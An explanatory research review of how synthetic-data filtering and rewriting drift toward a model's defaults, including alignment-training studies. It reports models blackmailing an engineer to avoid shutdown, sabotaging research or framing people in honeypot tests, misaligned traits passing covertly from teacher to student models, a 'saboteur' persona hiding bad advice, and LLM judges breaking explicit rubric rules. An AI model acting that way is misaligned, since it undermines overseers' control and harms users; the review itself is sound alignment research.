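As t grows, the outputs with the highest reward outweigh all others. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, for any K of at least 2, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to its highest-reward outputs. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit and stays the same in every round, and that the starting model gives some probability to outputs that reach the maximum. It also assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution. Real training sets are finite, so they can also lose rare texts by chance.

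Suppose that 30% of letters are in dialect and that the rewards make a default letter 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a dialect letter. One round lowers dialect's share to 22.2%, as in the earlier filter example, but here the next model starts from that lower share. The share falls to 5.3% after five rounds and 0.7% after ten.

Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so if the best dialect letters score exactly as high as the best default ones, both remain in the limit. Without an exact tie, even a tiny difference in reward eventually eliminates the lower-scoring kind, but this can take many rounds. If dialect starts at 30% of the letters and each round cuts its odds by 1%, its share is still 13.6% after 100 rounds.

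A filter that has a fixed pass mark and always judges the same text the same way has no further effect after one round of this idealised retraining, just as running it a second time on the same texts changes nothing. But a real model trained on the accepted texts will also write new texts that fail, so further rounds may keep changing its output.

A reward can favour some kinds of output even if it isn't defined in terms of them. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier labelled most confidently. The reward wasn't based on class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly uneven over ten rounds. The proportions stayed roughly equal when selected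 synthetic images made up a third of the training mix and real images made up the rest.

Mixing in reference data also guarantees a limit on divergence from that data, provided the selected synthetic share of the mix is below 1/K, where K is the number of samples each pick is made from. With four samples per pick, the share must be below 25%. At a share of 10%, the divergence never exceeds 0.41, however many rounds the loop runs. The reference data can also be unselected output from the first model, which is useful when real examples are scarce. But this would keep the loop near the generator's starting distribution, which may be the problem for a designer who wants unusual voices.

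### When preferences compete

The loop collapses onto one kind of output because it uses a single fixed reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same loop with two rewards. For each selection, the pipeline uses the first reward with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. For example, one judge might score dialect letters higher, and the other might score default letters higher.

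Falahati and colleagues proved that both kinds of output survive under these conditions:

1. The rewards are bounded, and each selection is from a large number of samples.
2. The outputs that score close to the maximum under one reward do not overlap with those that do so under the other, and the starting model produces both kinds.
3. All other outputs lose at least a fixed fraction of their share in every round.
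4. The probability q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂.

The two κ values measure leakage, meaning how much each reward also favours the other group. If the first reward scores the other group's outputs at least Δ₁ − ε below its maximum, and its own group's within ε of the maximum, then κ₁ is exp(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)). The second is defined in the same way. In the long run, the first group's share stays between

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂).

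If the pipeline uses the dialect-preferring judge for 30% of selections and both κ values are 0.1, between 22% and 33% of the letters end up in dialect. With no leakage, the dialect share is exactly q, even if the starting model wrote hardly any dialect. But if the pipeline uses that judge for only 5% of selections, the fourth condition fails. If, in addition, all letters within each group have equal scores and leakage is at its limit of 0.1, each round multiplies a small dialect share by about 0.6, and dialect disappears.

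The loop has to alternate between the judges, because averaging their scores gives a single reward again. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues then applies, and the data converge to the letters with the highest average score.

Experiments support the general idea but suggest that minorities are less safe than the theorem implies. Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two rewards, each favouring a different class of image, and measured the entropy of the resulting class distribution. Entropy is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if they are spread evenly over ten.

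| Use of the two rewards | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.098 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.791 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.036 |
| One reward only | 0.032 |

The measured entropy was 0.036, which means nearly all the images belonged to one class. If they had settled at 30% of one class and 70% of the other, the entropy would have been 0.61. The minority reward had almost no lasting effect, although it was used for nearly a third of the selections. Using five rewards equally often raised the entropy to 1.687 and improved a standard measure of image quality.

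The two preferences also need to be far enough apart. In simulations with points on a plane, the model kept two separate groups when the preferred locations were well separated, but collapsed to a compromise when they were less than about 2 units apart. GPT-2, a small language model, behaved similarly when the rewards favoured two different text lengths, and its outputs varied more in length when the targets were further apart. Length is easy to score, so this is only a first step toward showing that competing judges can preserve different voices.

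### Three filters over ten generations

A filter can also slow the loss of variety. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, started with 50,000 human-written passages and retrained LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them, so changes passed from one generation to the next only through the data.

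They compared three ways of selecting the passages. One kept everything, one kept a random 70%, and one kept the best-scoring 70%. For the scores, LLaMA-2 13B tested whether a reader could use a passage to answer questions, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. With LLaMA-2 7B as the generator, the results were:

| Measure | Start | No filter, generation 10 | Random 70%, generation 10 | Best-scoring 70%, generation 10 |
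|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between sentence form and meaning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations of known elements | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The random filter made no detectable difference, as the covariance formula for filters would predict. The quality filter kept the first two measures above their starting values and limited the change in the third. It also preserved a wider range of sentence constructions, with an entropy of 4.28 bits compared with 3.14 without a filter.

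Without a filter, rare forms disappeared first. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Rare irregular verbs became regular within three generations. For example, "wrung" became "wringed". A letter full of rhetorical questions and unusual verb forms would presumably lose its distinctive style early.

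Guo and colleagues also estimated how quickly the chains approached a final state by fitting the change in each generation to Δ₀ · exp(−λn), where n is the generation. The rate λ was 0.18 without a filter and 0.09 with the quality filter, so the changes halved about every four generations without the filter and every eight with it. They give no rate for the random filter. The values at generation 10 are better evidence that the quality filter helped than its lower rate is, because changes of the same initial size add up to more when they fade more slowly. The unfiltered chain had not clearly reached a final state, since its match between form and meaning fell from 0.38 to 0.31 in the last three generations.

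The filter probably worked because it tested whether a passage communicated something rather than whether it looked typical. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with how closely a passage resembled the judge's own writing. A judge from another model family, Flan-T5-XL, gave almost the same result, with a match of 0.47 at generation 10. These results are evidence that filtering by a model does not necessarily speed up the move toward a default.

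This evidence is limited, however, because both generators date from 2023 and have only about seven billion parameters. The measures also concern grammar, so a filter could do well on all of them and still remove minority voices or values. Another measure, the Zipf exponent, describes how quickly word frequency drops from common to rare words. It is hard to interpret here because Guo and colleagues treat a fall in the exponent as a sign of narrowing, but a lower exponent normally means that word frequencies are more even.

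### A pipeline that runs once

The convergence theorems apply to many rounds, so they are little help in estimating how far a single run moves the data. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, one round of selection and training is just ordinary reweighting by a filter. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, irregular verb forms fell by 3.1% after one unfiltered generation and by 42.7% after ten. The match between form and meaning rose for three generations before it fell, so a short test would have made retraining appear to improve the data.

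The results on repeated revision apply within a single run if it includes several rounds. They show the direction of the drift better than its size, because most pipelines use far fewer than 50 rounds. When models were told to rephrase, Perez and colleagues often found it hard to tell the texts after a few rounds from those after the first, while looser instructions led to clearer differences. There may also be little reason to revise more than once, since a second round added nothing in the belief experiments of Slocum and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found that all three models overrated their translations even before the first revision.

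A pipeline that runs only once can also be a further round of an earlier loop. This happens if a developer trained its generator on an earlier model's output, filtered by a judge with the same preferences as the current one. The starting distribution p_0 then already contains the effects of the earlier selection, and comparing the new drafts with the new filtered data will miss them.

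## What this does to alignment training data

Developers use alignment training data to change a model's values or behaviour, but the judge in the pipeline is often that same model or a closely related one. The earlier formula for a judge's score used u(x) for a text's real quality and treated familiarity and authorship as distortions of the score. On questions of how an AI system ought to behave, however, the judge's assessment of quality itself depends on its existing values. Even a judge with no familiarity bias could reject the new behaviour because it rates the old behaviour higher.

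Old and new values usually agree about most documents, which makes the damage hard to see. Suppose that 1,000 drafts describe an AI system that should tell people unwelcome truths. In 900 of them the truth is welcome, so both sets of values lead to the same answer. In the other 100 the news is bad, and the system is frank in 80 and evasive in 20. The judge penalises bluntness, so it passes 40% of the frank documents about bad news and 90% of everything else. That leaves 32 frank and 18 evasive documents about bad news, so the frank share falls from 80% to 64%. Over the whole dataset, the share that fits the target falls only from 98.0% to 97.9%.

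Written criteria limit this problem only if they settle what to do when two of them conflict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the exact results of comparing two answers on five criteria, such as correctness and concision. They instructed the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on some criterion and worse on none, and to leave the matter open if the criteria conflicted. The models got every clear case right, but in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. In all 577 instances where a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, it chose the one favored by the majority of the criteria, although the prompt had banned that method.

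Three models with reasoning on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helps less when the criteria don't specify how to handle trade-offs and the judge has to read the answers itself. In that setting, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. These tasks involved arithmetic and formatting, so the results are not evidence that judges fall back on old moral values. But a constitution that includes both honesty and kindness without specifying how to trade them off has the same kind of gap, and a judge may settle a conflict between them without recording how.

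### What filtering did in "Teaching Claude Why"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this difficulty in its own training. It had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. The paper's main measure is the average rate of misaligned actions in three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was initially 22%.

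The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test. They then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, after a judge removed those in which the AI system gave in to temptation. The misalignment rate fell only to 15%, even though every remaining transcript showed good behaviour in a situation very like the test.

Filtering with the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's preference training, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude itself at the time, was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in such situations. This is the clearest reported case of a judge with the old values, but they give no exact figure for the filter's performance and did not test their explanation.

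The rate fell much further when the researchers changed an earlier stage, adding instructions to the system prompt while Claude was answering and removing them before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Training on these answers, which went through the same kind of filter, cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. Training on nearly three times as much data cut the rate to about 1%.

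The first filter could disappoint even if its judge made no mistakes, because it checked only what the AI system did. The transcripts it passed showed the same behavior as the better ones but differed in their reasoning. In one ordinary transcript, an AI system that assesses damaged fishing vessels declines to sabotage a rival and briefly mentions its "core programming" and integrity. In a transcript generated with the added instructions, a system tempted to falsify performance data sets out its obligations, objects that the measure is unfair and looks for a proper channel to complain. The generator rarely wrote this kind of reasoning without those instructions, and a filter cannot add it to drafts that lack it. The study did not include a judge that looked specifically for ethical reasoning, so we don't know how much of it such a judge could have found in the original drafts.

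A low rate of misbehavior on these honeypots can also exaggerate how much a model's values have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### The rewriting step that mattered most

The same study contains the strongest evidence that rewriting can help. Kutasov and colleagues built a "difficult advice" dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI system what to do. The system itself is never tempted, so the data look quite unlike the test. The pipeline worked as follows:

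1. Claude read the constitution and listed principles relevant to the problem.
2. For each principle, it proposed types of prompt and specific scenarios.
3. It wrote a system prompt and a user's message for each scenario.
4. It rewrote these prompts to make them better and to remove recurring patterns, such as users who introduce themselves by name.
5. It answered each prompt, with an added instruction that included a part of the constitution about safety.
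6. A new instance of Claude saw the prompt, the answer and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible.

The researchers then removed single steps and trained again. The table puts the results beside those for the honeypot data:

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, filtered by a judge | 15% |
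| Honeypot transcripts with the best added instructions, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all steps, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, so rewriting the prompts had no clear effect. Without the final rewrite of the answers, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

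One finished example shows what the rewriting aimed for. A security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defensive actions. Claude declines to name a number, says that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and suggests separate rules for reversible and risky measures. It opens in a very ordinary voice for an AI assistant, calling the problem "genuinely difficult" and thanking the user for thinking carefully. The rewriting evidently changed what the data taught about values, but the study did not measure whether the answers also became more alike in style.

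Anthropic has not published the exact prompt for step 6, but it has published the one from a parallel pipeline that produces documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, podcasts and stories. In that prompt, Anthropic gives Claude the whole constitution and asks it to imagine which documents would have helped to form a perfectly aligned model. Anthropic warns against invented facts about the outside world, and against marking a document down for covering only one part of the constitution. Claude must first list the problems it finds and then supply a new version. The instructions are that most documents will need only minor edits, and that if a document is already good, Claude should "just copy it directly".

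Permission to copy a draft matters because it lets good drafts through unchanged. In the earlier formula for rewriting, λ is the fraction of a draft's distance from the default that survives, so λ is 1 for a copied document. Other parts of the prompt encourage changes. A model that has just listed a document's problems will probably change something. The prompt also asks for text that reads "as if they've been written by a model that has internalized the constitution", which would not fit a letter by a human character such as a retired ferry mechanic. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how many documents Claude copied, so it is unclear how much difference the permission made.

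The drafting stage of this pipeline is meant to produce documents in a variety of tones, including some that criticise the constitution, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. The next two stages rewrite each document to be as aligned as possible and score it for consistency with the constitution. A critical document can describe the constitution accurately, and Claude is prompted not to penalise a document for lacking balance, but these stages are still likely to soften the criticism. Counting the critical documents before and after the two stages would show whether this happens.

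The drafting prompt also bans seven common names, including Sarah and Chen. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning names tends to move repetition to other names.

For an early set of fictional stories, the researchers used a base model rather than an instruct model. They gave it a prompt containing the constitution and an introduction to a story about an AI system that lives by it, then had the model continue the text. This avoids some of the habits that instruct models acquire in post-training, although the study did not compare the results with stories by an instruct model. In one series of experiments, training on large sets of constitutional documents combined with stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

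### Does rewriting follow the instructions or the default?

These results suggest that a rewriting step moves data toward what the rewriter would write given everything in its prompt. The default m in the formula then depends on that prompt, and including a constitution in it moves m closer to the target.

Claude Sonnet 4 both generated the data and was trained on it, and the result strongly supports this reading. Its misalignment rate fell from about 22% to about 1%. If its rewriting had pulled every answer toward its usual behaviour, the rate should have stayed near 22%. The model could evidently write better answers when given the relevant principles than it produced without them.

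The ablation does not show that the constitution in the rewriter's prompt caused the improvement. The step 5 answers were also written with constitutional text in context, and training on them alone left the rate at 19%. Step 6 supplied the section relevant to the case instead of a general one about safety, explicitly asked for the closest possible fit, and gave Claude a draft to criticise and a second attempt. Removing step 6 removed all of these at once. The study reports neither a rewrite without the constitution, which would show whether any second attempt helps, nor a fresh answer with the relevant section in context, which would show whether the draft was necessary.

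The results also don't establish that rewriting works better than instructions at sampling time. Such instructions alone brought the rate to 3% with the honeypot data, but only to 19% with the advice data. However, the honeypot data closely resembled the test, was about ten times as large, and used different instructions. Kutasov and colleagues also expect newer models could combine some of the steps.

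A better test of conditioning would change the constitution and keep the rest of the pipeline fixed. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) came close to this, though its teacher model wrote new answers instead of rewriting old ones. It used 11 constitutions, each describing one character in about ten first-person statements. The characters included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a saboteur that hides bad advice behind apparent helpfulness. For each character, the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in view, and the student model answered the same prompts without it. Preference training then taught the student to favour the teacher's answers over its own default answers, which served as examples of what to avoid.

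In a second stage, each student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trained on both. The researchers found the prose much more varied in the conversations than in the reflections, and they credit the conversations with reducing the loss of quality from training a model on its own output.

The students came from three model families with different defaults. Their preferences among about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", had an average rank correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The saboteur constitution moved preferences in roughly the opposite direction, toward arguing and away from remorse. A single teacher can therefore produce data for quite different values if its prompt describes them. The figures may be somewhat too favourable, since the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, also judged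 which traits the students expressed, and a judge tends to give its own students higher ratings. All three students had fewer than ten billion parameters.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on written values in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a specification of the models' behaviour before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values if their documents covered different specifications.

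### What a filter lets through

A filter can also fail in the opposite direction, by passing documents that look right but teach something unwanted. The best-known example is subliminal learning, reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" through data unrelated to the trait. In one of their experiments, recounted in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, a copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

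Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary language, which is closer to a rewriting step. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects as faithfully as possible. A judge discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for fidelity, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. Training a student on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases from a model not told to love an animal. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not significant. Paraphrases of sentences that insulted the animal had about the same effect as paraphrases of unrelated ones. When the teacher told to love dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins are vicious, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1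 points.

A rewriting step could therefore preserve the meaning of every document and still pass on something of the rewriter. But later work has found several limits:

- **Different models.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer between models was substantially weaker than within one.
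- **Training method.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights alone. It was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.
- **Context.** In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt the figure was 12.9%, close to the original 8.9%.

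The effect nonetheless extends beyond number sequences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced it in eight further tasks, also with LoRA. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), students often still acquired the trait after the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), larger datasets conveyed hidden traits more precisely.

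These results are less worrying for a generator's ordinary defaults than they first appear. If teacher and student are the same model, the student already has the teacher's defaults, and if they are unrelated, little seems to pass between them. The risky case is a teacher that shares the student's base model but has since acquired different values. This would happen if a developer used an older, flawed version of a model to rewrite data for a successor built from the same base model. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that training all the weights might avoid the problem.

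*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher's trait may affect which prompts yield acceptable answers, so the set of surviving documents could also reveal the trait, even if each document is clean. In 8 of 10 conditions, students acquired more of the trait when the filter had kept less of the data, but this pattern was not statistically significant. Traits also passed to larger models when the filter kept most of the data.

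Data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed.

### A small set of stories with a large effect

The lighthouse keeper named Elias may be another case of data passing through selection with effects that nobody intended. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno found at least one of 11 telltale words in 88.3% of 20,000 stories by four current models. The 3,053 matching stories in OLMo 3's post-training data were unevenly spread over the stages of training:

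| Stage | Stories | Share with a telltale word |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The share is higher in the later stages, where training depends more on preferences and rewards. For preference training, the count covers only the accepted answer in each pair. The higher share would fit a selection process that favours safe, gentle stories. Much of the other fiction in the data was fan fiction or contained adult humour, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training steers models away from such material and toward what remains.

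The evidence does not establish a cause. The stages draw on different sources of prompts, and the share varies between sources from about 2% to 23%, so the rise may be unrelated to selection. Nobody has retrained the model without the 3,053 stories, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno themselves leave the role of safety and quality filters to future work. If the stories did cause the pattern, a few thousand documents were enough to set a default, so a value that filtering has reduced to a few thousand documents is not necessarily lost.

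### How long the effects last

Alignment documents are often used in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. If filtering or rewriting removes something from these documents, whether that matters depends on how much of midtraining's effect remains after post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the data contained about AI. The models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Models trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. In this experiment, a shortage of good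 examples did more harm than the presence of bad ones, which is a reason to worry about filters that discard unusual good documents along with the bad.

Part of the advantage survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. An early version of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that harmless further fine-tuning weakened the effects of post-training, so that models drifted back toward the misalignment rates they had after midtraining.

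Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about misaligned AI systems made it behave worse in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. But they rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training had the same aim as the documents.

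*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when fine-tuning examples conflict with earlier training documents. In its fictional setting, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter's fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured cost over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

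This result makes small errors in a pipeline look more serious. A rewriting step that adds "unless it would upset the customer" to one example in fifty would introduce conflicting evidence at the same rate, and an interview with the trained model might not reveal it. However, the experiment had no opposing examples, in which a dispatcher chose the charter over profit, while a real dataset would normally contain many. When Baines and colleagues included 10% of each kind, both motives still weakened.

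Concrete demonstrations also mattered. The charter had seven rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated only five. For the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced documents demonstrating these two rules with general descriptions of the rules. A filter or rewriter that turns specific incidents into general praise of a value would probably weaken the data in the same way.

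A model trained to adopt a character can still learn bad behaviour if later training rewards it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through this second stage, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the character training. By the end, the two models' rates were about equal. The character-trained model preceded 92% of its harmful answers with reasoning that its rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon".

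Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions with and without reasons for the rules and found little difference. This appears to contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, which holds that reasons matter more than examples of good behaviour, but the two studies tested rather different kinds of reasons. The reason Khursheed and colleagues gave for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, while Claude's rewritten advice in *Teaching Claude Why* reasoned about each case on its merits.

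Timing may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a three-billion-parameter model. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest when values conflicted. Models trained on them only in midtraining still ranked learning and creativity highest, as an ordinary model does, although they became harder to trick into giving harmful answers. But Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 10% of training captured most of the benefit. The studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues' gains also shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of ones written in the same character.

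The experiments suggest that alignment documents have lasting effects when later training agrees with them or is neutral, and much weaker effects when it contradicts them. Clean documents therefore cannot make up for a later dataset that has drifted back toward the default.

### Whose values are lost

The pull toward a default does the most harm when the target is far from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give an idea of which characters are far from the default. They had three open models play 275 roles and compared the average internal activity for each role with the activity during ordinary answers. The closest roles included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesizer, and the closest traits included calm, methodical, patient and diplomatic. The most distant roles included the zealot, the fool, the poet and the pirate, and the most distant traits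 included irreverent, sarcastic and petty.

Some distant traits, such as pettiness, are faults that few designers would mind losing. But a devout preacher, an angry campaigner and a mechanic who mocks his insurer also have voices and values far from a patient consultant's, and a dataset about how an AI system should treat such people needs them to sound like themselves. Lu and colleagues did not study filtering or rewriting, so their map shows which characters are probably most at risk, not how many a pipeline removes. The audits of filters on human text found more rejections for African American Language and for mentions of transgender people, which points to groups at risk for other reasons.

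People who hold a minority interpretation of a shared term can also lose out. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proposed rubric for detecting political bias, which relies on terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions understand these terms differently, and a model judging a borderline case has to choose one interpretation. A single model may apply the same interpretation to the whole dataset, hiding the disagreement that a panel of people would show, and readers can mistake its consistency for accuracy.

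When the default is close to the target, the same pull can do good. Suppose that there is one right value t for some feature, such as how frankly an AI system speaks, and that the drafts scatter around it with variance V. A rewriter keeps a fraction λ of each draft's distance from its own default, which lies at distance d from t. If the rewriter adds no random variation, the average squared error after rewriting is

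(1 − λ)² · d² + λ² · V.

Before rewriting it was V, so for λ below 1 the rewriting reduces the error whenever

d² < V · (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3V, so the rewriter improves the data on average as long as its default lies within about 1.7 standard deviations of the target. At d = 0, it cuts the squared error by three quarters. It makes the data worse if the default is further from the target, or if the variation was intended, as with a range of narrators.

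A constitution in the prompt should reduce d for the values it describes, which fits what happened with the difficult advice data. It would not reduce d for a voice it doesn't mention.

The distance between the default and the target depends on the situation as well as the model. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved in the honeypots largely because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the honeypots required it to act with tools. When the model gave advice in a chat with the constitution in its context, its answers were already close to the target. Its default was further off when it acted alone under pressure. The difficult advice dataset drew its examples from advice chats, where the default was good, and the values carried over to the situations where the model acted alone.

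## How to measure the pull and limit it

Developers can measure how far a pipeline has moved its data only if they keep the text it discards. They need to give every planned document an identifier, record the attributes they requested for it, and save its text after drafting, after each rewrite, and whenever a filter or deduplication step discards it. They can then compare the data before and after each stage to see what that stage changed.

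No published study seems to have followed one synthetic text dataset through all its stages in this way. The closest is *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026), which generated medical tables and compared them with real data at three stages. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another. After the pipeline removed cases it had labelled as hard, the synthetic data were less like the real data for most models and datasets.

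Text projects mostly publish totals for what their filters kept or removed. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) reports that a length filter removed 0.9% of questions, an overlap check 8.5%, language detection 3.1% and deduplication 24.7%. Each percentage is of that filter's own input, so about 66% of the questions passed all four. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool for building such pipelines. One of its pipelines kept 96,500 of 300,000 database queries, and another turned 50,000 starting points into about 7,000 usable search records. These totals show how strict a pipeline is, but not which kinds of text it removes. Greco and colleagues advise keeping rejected records with the checks they failed, and comparing the accepted data with the intended mix.

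### Acceptance rates by attribute

For an attribute A, such as dialect, the basic figure is

acceptance ratio = (accepted with A / drafted with A) ÷ (accepted without A / drafted without A).

A ratio of 1 means the filter left the share of dialect unchanged. In the earlier example of 300 dialect letters and 700 default ones, the ratio is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, so the odds of dialect fell by a third. Ratios from successive filters multiply if each is calculated from what that filter received.

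Rejection rates can exaggerate how much a filter changes the mix. A filter that rejects 4% of dialect letters and 1% of the others rejects dialect four times as often, but the acceptance ratio is 0.97, so the mix hardly changes.

An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

ratio × exp( ± 1.96 · √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ] ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of drafts. For the 1,000 letters, the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.73. With a tenth as many letters and the same rates, it runs from 0.49 to 0.90. Rare attributes therefore need a deliberately enlarged test set.

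Breaking filter results down by language can reveal problems that an average hides. *BhashaKritika* (2025) generated pretraining text in Indian languages and ran it through a perplexity filter. Most of the text passed, but the filter flagged more than 10% of the Tamil and Bengali text. These rates don't show whether the generator wrote those languages badly or the filter misjudged them.

Developers can separate these explanations by giving the judge pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 3,000 transcripts of customer-service calls. Changing the employee's name to suggest another ethnicity changed an average of 6.0% of the models' yes-or-no verdicts, and also adding linguistic cues raised this to 9.7%. Telling the models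 to be fair helped only modestly.

That flip rate counts changes in both directions, including random ones, so an audit should also report the net change. Suppose a judge evaluates 200 pairs of letters and passes only the standard version in 30 pairs and only the dialect version in 10. The flip rate is 20%, and the net loss for dialect is 10 percentage points.

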